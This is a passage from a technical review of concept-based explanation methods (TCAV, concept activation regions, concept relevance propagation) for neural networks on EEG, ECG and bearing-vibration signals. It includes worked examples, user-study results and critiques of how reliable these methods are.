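Brenner and colleagues independently studied what leads a network to classify an EEG as abnormal. They trained XceptionTime, a convolutional network, on 2,717 recordings that specialists had labeled normal or abnormal. It classified 85.1 percent of the 276 test recordings correctly. They then applied TCAV to the last four layers, using 75 examples per concept and holding some back to test the concept classifier. They averaged the scores over 100 random selections.

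The researchers cut their event examples to the length of the marked activity, which avoids the problem with 60-second windows. Spikes and both kinds of repeating discharge had significant scores in all four layers. Eye movements, technical artefacts and ordinary background activity mostly did not, although each of these groups had some high scores near the output. The researchers repeated the test on recordings from 45 of their own patients, using events marked by an epilepsy specialist. Spikes again had significant scores in all four layers, so that result does not depend on one hospital's labels or machines.

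Brenner and colleagues made two sets of examples for the frequency bands. For one, they filtered real EEGs so that only a single band remained. For the other, they generated sine waves in that band, distorted them and added noise. Only delta and theta, the two slowest bands, had significant scores with either set. Slow theta waves can indicate an abnormality in a patient who is awake, though they also occur with drowsiness and some medications.

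An artificial wave differs from a real EEG in many ways besides its frequency, so a CAV might simply separate artificial signals from real ones. A second analysis partly addresses this by comparing the bands with one another instead of with random EEGs. Theta was still significant in every layer, but delta no longer was, and the three faster bands now had high scores in some layers. The result for delta therefore depended on the control group, much as the result for NSAIDs did in patient records.

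The concepts based on patient data were the least successful. Sex had no significant influence, while age did in some layers. The classifiers for both were barely better than chance, so Brenner and colleagues caution that the network may not encode these concepts stably. Classifier accuracy was lowest in the final layers, so the isolated high scores for eye movements and artefacts there are hard to interpret.

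### Vibrations from a damaged bearing

A bearing lets a shaft turn on a ring of small balls that run between an inner and an outer ring. If one ring has a pit in it, every passing ball strikes the pit and makes the machine ring briefly. Engineers can calculate how often this happens. With n balls of diameter d, a bearing of diameter D, a contact angle α and a shaft that turns f times a second, the rates of impact for a damaged outer and inner ring are

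outer = (n/2) · f · (1 − (d/D) cos α)

inner = (n/2) · f · (1 + (d/D) cos α).

For a bearing with nine balls, d/D = 0.2, a contact angle of zero and 30 turns a second, the rates are 108 and 162 impacts a second.

Decker, Lebacher and Tresp (2023) used these formulas to simulate their concepts in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks for Bearing Fault Detection with Vibration Concepts*. Each positive example is a train of impacts at the calculated rate, with added noise. Every impact sets off a high-pitched oscillation that dies away, and the strength, pitch and decay vary from example to example. The negative examples come from the same procedure but with a random impact rate. The two groups therefore differ only in impact rate, the property that defines the concept, which makes this the cleanest definition in any of these studies. An engineer who knows the formula knows what the concept means,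 even though nobody could confirm by eye that a trace contains 108 impacts a second.

Decker and colleagues trained five kinds of network on real recordings from two laboratories to tell healthy bearings from those with inner or outer faults, and probed the last layer before the output. On the recordings from Case Western Reserve University, all five were highly accurate. But the linear classifier could clearly separate the concept examples only in DenseNet and ResNet, so the researchers discarded the TCAV scores for the other three. Those networks evidently detected the faults well without arranging the impact rates so that a flat boundary could separate them.

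Of the two remaining networks, DenseNet always had the higher TCAV scores on the Case Western data, although their test accuracy was almost identical. Decker and colleagues would therefore choose DenseNet, since it appears to use the cue that an engineer would use. On recordings from Paderborn University, where the damage came from realistic wear, DenseNet had TCAV scores of around 80 percent for outer faults and much lower ones for inner faults. It also detected 89 percent of the outer faults but only 60 percent of the inner ones. The network may miss inner faults because it does not use their impact rate, which would be a useful diagnosis. But the evidence is one network and two types of fault, so the match between TCAV scores and detection rates could be a coincidence.

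The percentages may also reflect the share of CAVs whose direction raises the class score, rather than the share of signals sensitive to the concept. If only a linear step separates the probed layer from the class score, a single CAV can only score 0 or 1, so an average of 80 percent over ten CAVs would mean that eight of them scored 1.

### Regions instead of directions

The three discarded networks show a limit of TCAV, which needs a flat boundary between examples with and without the concept. Training does not specifically encourage a network to form one. In *Concept Activation Regions*, Crabbé and van der Schaar illustrate this with a layer of two units. The striped animals, tigers and zebras, lie at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), while lions and cows lie at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). No straight line separates the striped animals from the others, even though the layer separates the four kinds of animal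 perfectly.

Crabbé and van der Schaar therefore look for a region instead of a direction. They start with a kernel κ, a function that is large when two activations are close together. For an activation h, they define the concept density as

ρ(h) = average of κ(h, p) over positive examples p − average of κ(h, q) over negative examples q.

With κ = exp(−distance²), an animal at (0.9, 0.8) has an average closeness of 0.48 to the striped animals and 0.03 to the others. Its density is about 0.44, which is positive, so the animal lies in the striped region. In practice, a support vector classifier finds the region's curved border, because it needs only some of the examples and so runs faster. The TCAR score is the share of a class's inputs whose activations fall inside the region.

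In a time-series experiment, the researchers trained a network with three convolutional layers to label heartbeats from the MIT-BIH database as normal or abnormal. The concepts were the four kinds of abnormal beat that cardiologists had annotated, such as premature ventricular beats. With 200 positive and 200 negative examples per concept, TCAR's curved boundary was more accurate on new beats than TCAV's flat one, especially in the deeper layers. The researchers then compared each method's scores in the second-to-last layer with the true share of each class that showed each concept. The correlation was 0.99 for TCAR and 0.74 for TCAV, over only eight pairs of class and concept.

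The higher accuracy is good evidence that a flat boundary can miss a concept that the layer does encode. The correlations are less convincing, because TCAR and TCAV measure different things. TCAR measures the share of a class's inputs that have the concept, so with an accurate concept classifier it will almost automatically match the true share. If the layer encoded fusion beats but the network's output did not depend on them, only the TCAR score could be high. Crabbé and van der Schaar's method detects concepts better, but it drops the part of TCAV that measures a concept's effect on the output, which matters to a user who wants to know what the prediction depends on.

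### Removing a concept from the input

One can also test a concept without looking at any hidden layer. *Conceptual Explanations of Neural Network Prediction for Time Series* (Küsters, Schichtel and colleagues, 2020) evaluates how abstract properties of the input, which an expert can help choose, affect a model's behaviour. Vielhaben and colleagues describe a method of this kind, in which the user designs filters, applies them to the input and measures the change in accuracy. For instance, to test whether an EEG network depends on theta waves, one could filter out everything between 4 and 7 cycles a second and rerun the test recordings.

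This works for any model, and Küsters and colleagues report that their method identified the causes of correct predictions on three time-series datasets. It also avoids doubt about whether a CAV represents its concept, because the user knows exactly what the filter removes. However, a filtered signal may look like nothing the network saw in training, and accuracy could fall for that reason alone. Many concepts also cannot be filtered out: an engineer can remove a frequency band from a vibration signal, but there is no obvious filter for "fusion beat".

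### Concepts that nobody listed

TCAV gave its clearest results where specialists had already defined what to look for. Cardiologists had thresholds, EEG specialists had labelled events, and engineers had a formula for impact rates. Wagner and colleagues consider ECGs especially suitable because software can measure the features in cardiologists' rules, and they note that other fields, such as medical imaging, often lack such agreed features. TCAV found little that was stable for age and sex, which are easy to look up but have no agreed appearance on an EEG.

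The method can also test only concepts that someone has already named. In the Paderborn recordings with artificial damage, DenseNet and ResNet mostly had scores around or below 50 percent for the impact rates, although the classifier could separate the concept examples. Decker and colleagues conclude that both networks relied on other patterns in the signal, but the scores don't identify them. They could be legitimate signs of damage that engineers have not described, or a hum peculiar to the test rig. Holzapfel, Posada Moreno and Trimpe (2025), in *Concept Extraction for Time Series with ECLAD-ts*, look for concepts in the network's own activations instead, partly because convolutional networks are prone to learning shortcuts, which a user is unlikely to think of testing.

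## Concept relevance propagation on a heartbeat classifier

Concept relevance propagation (CRP), which Achtibat and colleagues introduced, also works without labelled examples of a concept. For a single prediction, it calculates how much each hidden unit contributed and which parts of the input that contribution came from. It then shows other inputs in which the same unit was important.

### Passing the score backwards

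CRP is an extension of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which starts from the class score and passes it back through the network one layer at a time. Suppose unit i has activation aᵢ and feeds into unit j with weight wᵢⱼ. Its contribution to j is zᵢⱼ = aᵢwᵢⱼ. LRP takes the relevance of j, written Rⱼ, and divides it among the units that feed into j in proportion to their contributions. A unit that feeds into several others adds up what it receives from each:

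Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) · Rⱼ.

For each j the shares add up to 1, so the total relevance stays the same from layer to layer. The relevances of the inputs therefore add up to the class score.

As an invented example, a network has two inputs, two hidden units (A and B) and one output. The first input contributes 1.5 to A and 0.25 to B, and the second contributes 0.5 to A and 0.75 to B, so A has an activation of 2 and B has an activation of 1. A contributes 3 to the output and B contributes 1, so the output is 4.

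In the backward pass, A has a relevance of 3. The first input supplied three quarters of A's activation, so it receives three quarters of A's relevance, which is 2.25, and the second input receives 0.75. B's relevance of 1 splits into 0.25 for the first input and 0.75 for the second. The first input ends up with 2.25 + 0.25 = 2.5 and the second with 0.75 + 0.75 = 1.5. These add up to 4, which matches the combined relevance of A and B.

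In real networks, most units also add a constant, called a bias, which absorbs some of the relevance. If A added a constant of 0.5 and still had a relevance of 3, the inputs would receive 1.8 and 0.6, and the remaining 0.6 would go to the constant. *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks* (2026) treats the constants as extra nodes and measures how much of the output they absorb in an image classifier.

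Negative contributions cause a bigger problem. If the inputs contributed 2.1 and −2.0 to A, the sum would be only 0.1, and a relevance of 3 would split into 63 and −60. These still add up to 3, but two numbers that large would make the rest of the map hard to see. Analysts therefore use modified rules. One adds a small number to the denominator, another counts only positive contributions, and a third ignores the contributions and divides the relevance equally. Achtibat and colleagues use all three in different parts of their image networks. The map thus depends partly on which rules the analyst picks.

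### One hidden unit at a time

The LRP map in the example, (2.5, 1.5), combines the relevance that passes through A with the relevance that passes through B. CRP separates the two by masking all hidden units except the chosen ones during the same backward pass. Masking a unit means setting its relevance to zero before passing the rest on.

| Hidden units left unmasked | First input | Second input | Total |
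|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.25 | 0.75 | 3 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1 |
| A and B (ordinary LRP) | 2.5 | 1.5 | 4 |

The first input matters almost entirely through A, while the second matters equally through A and B. If A responded to a steep drop in the signal and B to a low level, the first row would show where the drop was and that it accounted for three quarters of the score.

In a convolutional network, Achtibat and colleagues treat each channel as one concept, because its filter detects the same pattern at every position, and they sum the channel's relevance over all positions. They can also leave several channels unmasked. If the channels are in the same layer, the map shows relevance that passed through any of them. If they are in different layers, it shows only relevance that passed through chosen channels in both layers. *Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations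 via hierarchical testing* (2026) applies the same procedure to a one-dimensional convolutional network that takes DNA sequences as input. A map for one filter shows which letters of the sequence the filter relied on for a given cell type.

Relevance is how much of the actual score came through a unit, which differs from the sensitivity that TCAV measures. If A's activation were zero in some heartbeat, its relevance would be zero too, even though the score would rise if A became active.

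The mask also applies only during the backward pass. The network has already computed its output of 4 with both units, so CRP does not show what the output would have been without A. To test whether relevance picks out the units that matter, Achtibat and colleagues switched off channels in VGG-16, an image classifier. In a late layer with 512 channels, switching off the 20 most relevant ones cut the network's confidence by 95 percent on average. When they began with the least relevant channels, the network remained confident until only a handful were left. This is good evidence that the ranking is meaningful, but they ran the test on photographs and not on the heartbeat network.

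A later paper, *Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework* (Xiong, Schnake and colleagues, 2026), questions whether relevance scores from different layers are comparable. Xiong and colleagues point out that earlier methods define the relevance of hidden units only through a procedure that specifies how to propagate, what to mask and when to stop. They start instead from the relevance of each path through the network. Their example network has four paths from an input to the output, with relevances of 2.25, 0.75, 0.25 and 0.75. The relevance of a hidden unit is the sum of the relevances of the paths through it, and an input's value on the LRP map is calculated the same way. Xiong and colleagues scale the path relevances to add up to 1, which puts every layer on the same scale.

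### Examples in which the unit mattered

A map for one channel shows where the channel detected a feature, but not what that feature is. The usual remedy is to search a dataset for the samples that activate the channel most strongly. Achtibat and colleagues instead propose relevance maximisation (RelMax), which picks the samples in which the channel had the highest relevance for the prediction.

Selecting examples by activation and by relevance can give different results because a strongly active unit may have no effect on the output. Suppose the output unit subtracts the activation of unit Q from that of unit P and sets negative results to zero. In one heartbeat, P has an activation of 5 and Q has 6, so the output is zero and P has no relevance. In another, P has an activation of 2 and Q has 0.5, so the output is 1.5, with a relevance of 2 for P and −0.5 for Q. Selecting by activation would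 favor the first heartbeat as an example of what P does, although P made no difference there, while RelMax would select the second.

Achtibat and colleagues examined a channel in VGG-16 that was most strongly activated by photographs including spider webs and whiskers, which suggests that it detects thin white lines. The photographs chosen by RelMax mostly contained writing. The network was using the channel to spot faint watermarks, which many training pictures of safes, whistles and can openers had. An analyst who looked only at the most activating photographs would probably have missed this shortcut.

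Another channel responded most strongly to brightly coloured vehicles. In its top-ranked photograph, of an ambulance, it accounted for only 0.8 percent of the layer's relevance, ranking 27th among the channels. In a photograph of an alligator it ranked second, with 5.1 percent, apparently because it also responds to coarse, scaly patterns. Such polysemantic units, which respond to several unrelated patterns, are a problem for RelMax too, because its top few examples may all show the same pattern.

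RelMax also has a bias: it tends to rank inputs with high class scores first, because relevance starts from the class score and these inputs have more relevance to distribute. Its examples are therefore mostly clear-cut cases, which may not much help a doctor understand a doubtful one. Achtibat and colleagues suggest looking at examples selected by activation as well as by relevance, because activation shows what a channel can respond to and relevance shows what the network uses it for.

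### A ventricular beat, traced back two layers

Achtibat and colleagues then applied CRP to their small heartbeat network. They plotted relevance along the ECG trace and used RelMax to choose reference heartbeats for individual channels. Each channel can respond to far less than a whole heartbeat, so they cropped the examples to the receptive field, leaving snippets of 0.06 seconds for the first filter layer and 0.39 seconds for the third.

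The example is a beat that the network correctly classified as ventricular. It is the end of either a premature ventricular contraction, which comes before the next normal beat is due, or an escape beat, which occurs when the normal beat fails to arrive. Signs that a beat started in the ventricles include a wide QRS complex and a tall R wave followed by a negative S wave, which looks like a peak and then a valley.

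Most of the relevance on the LRP map lay on a steep fall at the start of the trace and a slight rebound after it. The researchers selected two regions of the trace and looked up which channels contributed most relevance in each. In the third filter layer (features.6 in the code), they found channel 1, which responds to a "highly peaking signal", and channel 41, which responds to a "low, rising signal".

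CRP can also show which earlier channels contribute to a channel, because the relevance of channel 41 can be traced back through the earlier layers. Achtibat and colleagues traced it to the first filter layer, features.0, where they found one channel for high signal values and one for low values. Each contributed to both third-layer channels. This is plausible because the third layer covers enough of the signal to combine a high stretch and a low stretch into a fall.

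Channel 41 had the highest average relevance for ventricular beats. Achtibat and colleagues take this as a sign that the network has correctly learned what distinguishes these beats. But they add that the channel accounts for only 4.4 percent of the total absolute relevance, which counts negative relevance as positive so the two don't cancel out.

Channel 41 has 4.4 percent of the relevance, almost three times the 1.6 percent it would have if all 64 channels in the layer were equally relevant, but more than 95 percent is in other channels. If no other channel has more than 4.4 percent, it takes at least twelve channels to make up half the total, and someone would have to look at the snippets for each one and find a description. The explanation is accurate, but a cardiologist who read only about channel 41 would know very little about how the network reached its answer.

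There are other reasons to doubt that the network has learned the cardiologist's rule. Each piece of ECG starts at the R-peak, so the rising side of the spike is missing and the input never contains the full width of the QRS complex. Achtibat and colleagues mention that the timing between beats also matters but doesn't show up in their plots. Vielhaben and colleagues later looked at frequencies and found that a classifier for the same heartbeat data often relied most on the average level of the signal.

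### Putting a channel into words

The paper interprets channel 41 in two ways. The caption of the ECG figure calls it "low, rising signal", but the accompanying text says it detects a high amplitude followed by a valley. Both could be right, since 0.39 seconds is long enough for a fall, a valley and the start of a rebound. But the two descriptions would mean different things to a cardiologist. A peak followed by a valley is a known sign of a ventricular beat, while a low, rising signal might be the trace returning to normal after any deep wave. The relevance scores are the same under either description, so they don't show which is better.

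Achtibat and colleagues say that CRP works for other kinds of data as long as people can see the data in a form they can interpret. The ECG trace meets this condition because physicians are used to reading it, but the condition is demanding for a method meant to explain networks in general. An ECG is about as favourable a case as time series offer, and one channel still received two descriptions. The researchers suggest adding mathematical descriptions of the snippets in future, or something like the point-scoring systems that cardiologists already use.

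They also warn that reference examples can be too abstract to understand, because a network may not divide up the world as people do. In one photograph of a koala, several of the most relevant channels responded to the animal's face, but the researchers could not tell what each had detected there. They had similar trouble with a network trained only on birds, whose reference examples were all birds. Birds of one species share so many features that it was hard to see which of them a channel responded to. Adding photographs of other things made it clear that one channel detected red spots and another detected dots.

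Heartbeats are even more alike than birds, especially when they are all cut at the same peak. If every snippet for a channel shows a fall, a valley and a rebound, a reader can't tell which of these the channel depends on. The remedy that worked for birds might work here too, perhaps with simulated waves that have a fall but no rebound. But these would be unlike anything in the training data, and the network might respond to them oddly. Such inputs also tend to get low class scores, so RelMax would rarely select them without the layer-by-layer rescaling of relevance that Achtibat and colleagues describe.

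Later work has tried to automate the interpretation of units. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) uses CRP to score each unit's importance, and adds a clarity score based on how similar the unit's examples are to one another. The clarity score could help an analyst set aside channels with dissimilar examples, but it would not help with channel 41 if its snippets all look alike and the difficulty is deciding which part of them matters.

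*LLEXICORP* (Kůr, Bajger and colleagues, 2025) gives the examples and maps to a language model, which names each channel and writes an explanation in ordinary sentences. The paper does this for photographs, so that experts don't have to inspect and name every channel by hand. For a picture of a cheeseburger, one of the most relevant channels had reference images of wooden sticks, and its map covered the French fries. The language model wrote that fries resemble the sticks in shape and often come with cheeseburgers. This may well be true, but the model would probably have written an equally sensible explanation for a different match.

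Their sample explanation also shows how easily a summary can overstate what is known about a network. It names five concepts behind the classification of a lizard and gives each a percentage, from 40.62 for "lizards" down to 8.14 for round openings. The percentages add up to exactly 100, as if no other channel in the layer had contributed. In a summary like this, channel 41 could look like the main reason for a ventricular diagnosis, although it accounts for 4.4 percent of it.

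### A test with 125 people

Achtibat and colleagues used images to test whether CRP helps people understand a network. They trained two versions of VGG-16 on photographs. For the first, only 30 of the classes had a thick black border, so the network learned to use it as a shortcut. For the second, every photograph had the border, which made it useless as a clue. Cropping out the border lowered the first network's class score by 31.2 percent on average and the second's by 0.3 percent, so the researchers knew the right answer about whether each network used the border.

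They recruited 125 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and assigned 25 to each of five explanation methods. Each person saw 14 explanations, seven from each network, and judged whether the border had affected the prediction. Participants also rated their confidence and the clarity of the explanations. Guessing would be correct 50 percent of the time.

| Method | Correct answers | Reported confidence | Reported clarity |
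|---|---|---|---|
| CRP with RelMax examples | 80.9% | 76.1% | 64.1% |
| Grad-CAM | 63.7% | 70.5% | 64.9% |
| SHAP | 58.3% | 74.2% | 67.7% |
| LRP | 56.6% | 74.3% | 71.8% |
| Integrated gradients | 51.7% | 77.0% | 70.7% |

CRP far outperformed the other four methods on the task, all of which produce ordinary attribution maps, and each difference was statistically significant. People who saw CRP explanations recognised 89.1 percent of the cases in which the border mattered and ruled it out in 72.6 percent of the cases in which it didn't. Integrated gradients did barely better than guessing, much like the attribution maps in the study by Kim and colleagues, yet its users were the most confident.

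CRP came last in reported clarity, despite its large lead over Grad-CAM in accuracy. It was clearly behind LRP and integrated gradients in clarity, but only 0.8 points behind Grad-CAM, which is less than the standard error of either figure. Achtibat and colleagues think the amount of information may have overwhelmed some participants, who saw four concepts at once, each with a map and several reference images. Participants' sense of clarity was evidently a poor guide to whether they had understood the network, so a hospital that chose an explanation method based on doctors' preferences could easily pick the wrong one.

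The size of CRP's advantage is harder to judge. Its explanations included a short text label for each concept, suggested by a program and refined by the researchers where necessary. The attribution maps had no labels, so some of the benefit may have come from the researchers' own reading of the examples. Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge that differences in training, and the participants' advance knowledge that they were looking for a border, may also have affected the results.

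Anyone can also recognise a black border in a reference image. The study therefore shows that people can use CRP when they can read the examples, but it did not test whether they can read ECG snippets. A comparable test could train one heartbeat network to rely on a planted artefact and another to ignore it, then ask cardiologists to tell the two networks apart using unlabelled snippets.

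## The argument that concept explanations inherit unreadable features

CRP is useful only if someone can interpret its reference examples. Vielhaben and colleagues raised a similar objection to concept-based explanations in general, which they said "still suffer from the limited interpretability of the features they are based on".

The quotation is half of one sentence in a review of earlier work. In the other half, Vielhaben and colleagues grant that concept explanations make networks easier to interpret by putting a prediction next to typical examples of a concept. They give no argument for the criticism before moving on to other methods. They are not hostile to concept methods, since two of them, Lapuschkin and Samek, also helped to develop CRP.

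Whether the criticism is right depends on what "features" means. Vielhaben and colleagues probably had input features in mind, because they had just complained that people cannot read single time points. But concept methods work on hidden layers, so the features a concept is "based on" could equally be hidden units or directions. The two meanings lead to different arguments. If the features are inputs, the argument goes like this:

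1. A concept explanation tells people what a concept is by showing them pieces of the input, either highlighted or as reference examples.
2. People learn what the concept is only if they can read those pieces.
3. People cannot read raw time series.
4. Therefore, people do not learn what the concept is.

If the features are hidden, it goes like this:

1. A concept explanation links a pattern that people understand, such as a wide QRS complex, to a unit or direction in a hidden layer.
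2. The explanation is correct only if the unit or direction follows that pattern and nothing else.
3. Units often respond to several patterns, and directions often follow something that merely tends to occur with the concept.
4. Therefore, the explanation often describes the network wrongly.

Both versions are reconstructions, and each has a premise that is true of some methods and signals but false of others.

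### Signals that people cannot read

The argument about inputs applies most directly to CRP. If a reader can make no sense of a channel's reference examples, they learn little more from the explanation than the channel's share of the relevance, such as 4.4 percent for channel 41.

Examples can mislead people even when they are easy to see. Achtibat and colleagues looked at photographs that strongly activated one channel of an image network, and noticed a red spot on a bird's head and a blue spark from a drill. They then cropped each photograph to the receptive field and blacked out everything with less than 40 percent of the strongest relevance. This left the stripes on the bird's breast and some hair-like sparks, so the channel apparently detected thin stripes.

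Cropping helps with photographs because striped feathers still look striped without the rest of the bird. A cropped ECG is harder to interpret because, without the rest of the heartbeat, a reader may not know whether a slope belongs to the QRS complex or the T wave, and a cardiologist would interpret the two differently.

TCAV largely avoids this problem because its concepts come with names, so a doctor can understand a result about wide QRS complexes without looking at any ECG. But the doctor has to trust that the name is accurate.

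The argument also assumes that the reader cannot read the signal, but cardiologists can read ECGs. *Explainable AI (XAI) for Arrhythmia detection from electrocardiograms* (2025) describes a survey of medical professionals about explanations for a heartbeat classifier. They preferred saliency maps, a kind of attribution map, to counterfactual visualisations, which show how the signal would have to change for the classifier to give a different answer. They said the maps corresponded more clearly to how they interpret ECGs. They were choosing between two options, but their preference suggests that doctors can use highlighted time points, at least on a signal they know well.

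### What people without medical training preferred

Vielhaben and colleagues cite one user study to support their view that time points are hard to read. For *How Can I Explain This to You?*, Jeyakumar, Noor and colleagues (2020) recruited 455 people through Mechanical Turk and collected 4,970 responses. Each question showed an input, the network's answer and two explanations from different methods, and the participant picked the better explanation. The inputs were photographs, short texts, spoken words and heartbeats from the MIT-BIH database.

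One method showed similar examples from the training data, while the others highlighted parts of the input. The table gives the percentage of times participants chose each method when it was offered. Jeyakumar and colleagues left out combinations where the method would have been difficult to adapt.

| Method | Photographs | Text | Audio | ECG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar training examples | 89.6 | 43.7 | 70.9 | 84.8 |
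| Grad-CAM++ | 50.8 | – | 48.1 | 42.0 |
| Saliency maps | 39.4 | – | 46.1 | 40.4 |
| SHAP | 33.7 | 59.9 | 34.7 | 32.8 |
| LIME | 47.7 | 70.4 | – | – |
| Anchor | 38.9 | 25.8 | – | – |

People preferred examples to highlighting by a wide margin for ECGs, but by an even wider margin for photographs, which anyone can read. The difficulty of reading time series therefore can't be the whole explanation. People preferred highlighting only for text. These results fit the idea that highlighting works best when single features have a meaning on their own, as words do but pixels and time points don't. On this account, photographs have the same problem as ECGs.

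People may also have disliked what the highlighting showed. Jeyakumar and colleagues noticed that it sometimes marked flat stretches of an ECG instead of the spikes, and they suspect that such surprises made these methods less popular. If the network did rely on the flat stretches, the participants rejected an accurate explanation.

The study is more favorable to concept methods than Vielhaben and colleagues' use of it might suggest. To find similar examples, Jeyakumar and colleagues chose the training inputs whose activations in the last convolutional layer had the highest cosine similarity to those of the current input, meaning that they pointed in nearly the same direction. The method therefore used hidden features to select the explanations that people liked best, and CRP also explains its channels with examples.

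CRP's examples are harder to use, however. Jeyakumar and colleagues showed participants whole heartbeats that often matched the input closely, even in their position in the window and their noise. Participants only had to see that the beats looked alike. The reference examples for a CRP channel may share only one pattern, which the reader has to identify.

Jeyakumar and colleagues also warn that their results show what appeals to people without machine-learning knowledge, not which method is better. This matters for the ECGs because few participants could have judged whether an explanation made medical sense. To check that participants were paying attention, the researchers told them the correct diagnosis and asked only whether the network had got it right. In the study with the black borders, people rated CRP lowest for clarity but did best with it.

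### Units that respond to several things

The argument about hidden features would apply even if everyone could read ECGs perfectly. It starts from polysemantic units, such as a VGG-16 channel that responds to both brightly coloured vehicles and scaly patterns.

Achtibat and colleagues, who found this channel, were fairly optimistic about hidden units in 2022. They assumed for simplicity that each channel stands for one concept, and wrote that experience and experiments show units generally convey concepts people can understand. They also acknowledged that a concept may be spread over several channels. Their examples show that both readable and mixed channels exist, but not how common mixed channels are in networks for time series.

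One possible reason for mixed units is that a network may need to represent more patterns than it has units. *Probing the Probes* (Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke, 2025) describes this idea, known as the superposition hypothesis. Suppose a layer has two units, and a peak produces the activations (1, 0), a valley (0, 1) and a burst of noise (0.7, 0.7). The first unit responds to both peaks and noise. Using directions instead of units doesn't solve the problem in this example, because the direction for peaks, (1, 0), still gives 0.7 for noise. A plane has room for only two directions at right angles, but a layer with thousands of units has room for a huge number that are almost at right angles. Each pattern could therefore have its own direction with little overlap, even if most single units are mixed.

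Conversely, several channels can appear to share a concept but do different jobs. Achtibat and colleagues found a group of channels in VGG-16 that all responded to buttons. For pictures of remote controls, two channels for round buttons supported the correct answer and one for keyboard layouts counted against it. For laptops, the effects were roughly reversed. Someone who labelled all three channels "buttons" would miss the distinction that helped the network tell the two devices apart.

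CRP can partly remedy mixed channels by choosing reference examples separately for each class. The examples for one channel were a confusing mix. When Achtibat and colleagues looked separately at thimbles, chain mail and limpkins (a spotted bird), they saw that the channel detected regular dots. Choosing examples by class can also separate the patterns in a polysemantic channel if different classes use different patterns. This is less promising for the heartbeat network, which has only five classes, because one channel could respond to two unrelated patterns that both occur in ventricular beats.

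### Directions that follow something else

TCAV uses directions rather than single units, but these can also be misleading. Nicolson and colleagues describe three problems with them. They ran tests on Elements, a set of artificial images in which they controlled the colour, size, texture, position and other properties of each shape. They also chose how these properties determined the classes, so they knew what a network should have learned. They repeated the tests on ordinary photographs and examined a published skin cancer study as a practical case.

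The first is that a CAV can depend on position. If all the example images have stripes on the left, the CAV can represent "stripes on the left" instead of stripes in general. In a time series, it could similarly represent a pattern at a particular moment. This could easily happen with heartbeats that all start at the R-peak, because a given wave tends to come at about the same time in each. A CAV from one of the heartbeat network's filter layers might then represent a steep slope 0.1 seconds after the peak. A CAV from a later layer could hardly do so, because the network has averaged over time by then.

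CAVs can also be entangled, meaning they respond to more than one concept. A CAV labelled "striped" is entangled with "red" if it gives higher values for red things than for other things. TCAV then measures the effect of both concepts, but its score doesn't show this. In the skin cancer study, entanglement made the results impossible to interpret, and the choice of control images greatly changed what a CAV meant. Nicolson and colleagues list nine earlier papers on image networks that could have benefited from a check for entanglement. They recommend comparing the CAVs of related concepts, which would be useful for time series too.

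The third problem is that CAVs for the same concept in different layers are not consistent. They would be consistent if adding one CAV to the activations in an earlier layer always had the same effect as adding the other in a later layer. Suppose the earlier layer has one unit with activation a, its CAV is 1, and the next layer computes max(0, a − 1). When a = 0, adding the CAV raises a to 1, and the next layer's output stays at 0. When a = 2, adding the CAV raises the output from 1 to 2. No single CAV in the later layer can match both a change of 0 and a change of 1.

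High TCAV scores in four layers are therefore four different measurements, and an analyst who tests only one layer may get an unrepresentative result. Nicolson and colleagues recommend testing several layers and checking whether position matters, rather than abandoning CAVs. They also point out that a CAV for stripes on one side can reveal whether a network treats the two sides differently.

### Finding horses without having seen one

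Researchers usually check a CAV by measuring how accurately its linear classifier recognises new examples. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues showed that a classifier can pass this check without having learned the concept.

They trained a standard classifier for each of 148 kinds of object, such as horses, on activations from ResNet50, a common image network. The training set for horses had 50 pictures with a horse and 50 without. They then ran the classifier on more pictures without horses until it had misclassified 50 of them as containing one, and trained a second classifier to separate these 50 false alarms from other pictures without horses. Because none of these pictures contained a horse, the second classifier could learn only what the false alarms had in common, perhaps fields or fences.

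On new pictures with and without the object, the standard classifiers averaged 81 percent accuracy and the deliberately wrong ones 74 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The two CAVs for the same object had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, while the CAVs for "sink" and "toilet", two objects that often appear in the same room, had a similarity of 0.44.

The similarity of 0.62 probably overstates how much standard CAVs rely on the wrong cues. The false alarms were pictures that the first classifier had wrongly classified as horses, so a second classifier trained to recognise them was bound to resemble the first. Some of the shared cues may also be reasonable, since cows have legs and tails as horses do, and a CAV that responds to these is responding to more than background. Even so, a classifier's accuracy does not show that it has learned the concept. Wagner and colleagues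 interpreted a layer of their ECG networks only if the concept classifier was more than 70 percent accurate. On these photographs, the average classifier trained without pictures of its object would have passed that threshold.

Accuracy on the training examples is even less informative. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues could separate the training examples perfectly for all 148 objects, because the layer had far more dimensions than there were pictures. They suggest looking at what a CAV responds to. They also found that CAVs were generally better when they came from classifiers designed to ignore position and to use the part of the picture that contains the object.

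### Corgis and honeycombs

The CAV can also go wrong when every example clearly shows the right concept. Brown and Kvinge (2022), in *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification*, altered concept photographs by at most 8 units on the usual brightness scale from 0 to 255, or about 3 percent. For each photograph x, they looked for the small change δ that minimised

‖f(x + δ) − μ‖,

where f gives the activations in the chosen layer and μ is the average activation for photographs of something else.

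In one version of the attack, μ came from 1,000 unrelated photographs. Brown and Kvinge altered 40 pictures of striped textures in this way and ran TCAV 70 times, with a new set of 50 random control photographs each time. They did the same for other concepts and measured the average conceptual sensitivity instead of counting signs. After the attack, scales seemed much less important for recognising snakes, although the effect varied by layer and species. The attack also worked on two networks that Brown and Kvinge had not used to alter the pictures. Every layer they show for these networks was sensitive to stripes in pictures of zebras before the attack, and none was afterwards.

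In another version, they moved the activations for corgis towards those for honeycomb textures. TCAV then indicated that corgis were important for recognising honeycombs.

Brown and Kvinge changed a CAV's meaning without visibly changing the concept in the pictures. They did this with noise designed to distort TCAV's results, which an ordinary analyst's examples don't contain, so their results don't show how often CAVs are wrong in ordinary use. Something similar could happen by accident with time series if the concept examples and the controls come from different machines, as they may have for Madsen and colleagues' fist movements.

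All of this evidence about CAVs comes from images, but the reasoning about layers applies to any network with non-linear steps, and a linear classifier will use whatever separates its examples in any kind of data. How closely a CAV matches its concept probably depends on the data. ECGs have no background scenery, but signs of the same disease often occur together, and it may be harder to find ECGs that show one sign without the others than to find photographs of horses without fields or fences.

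### Clean units and clear displays

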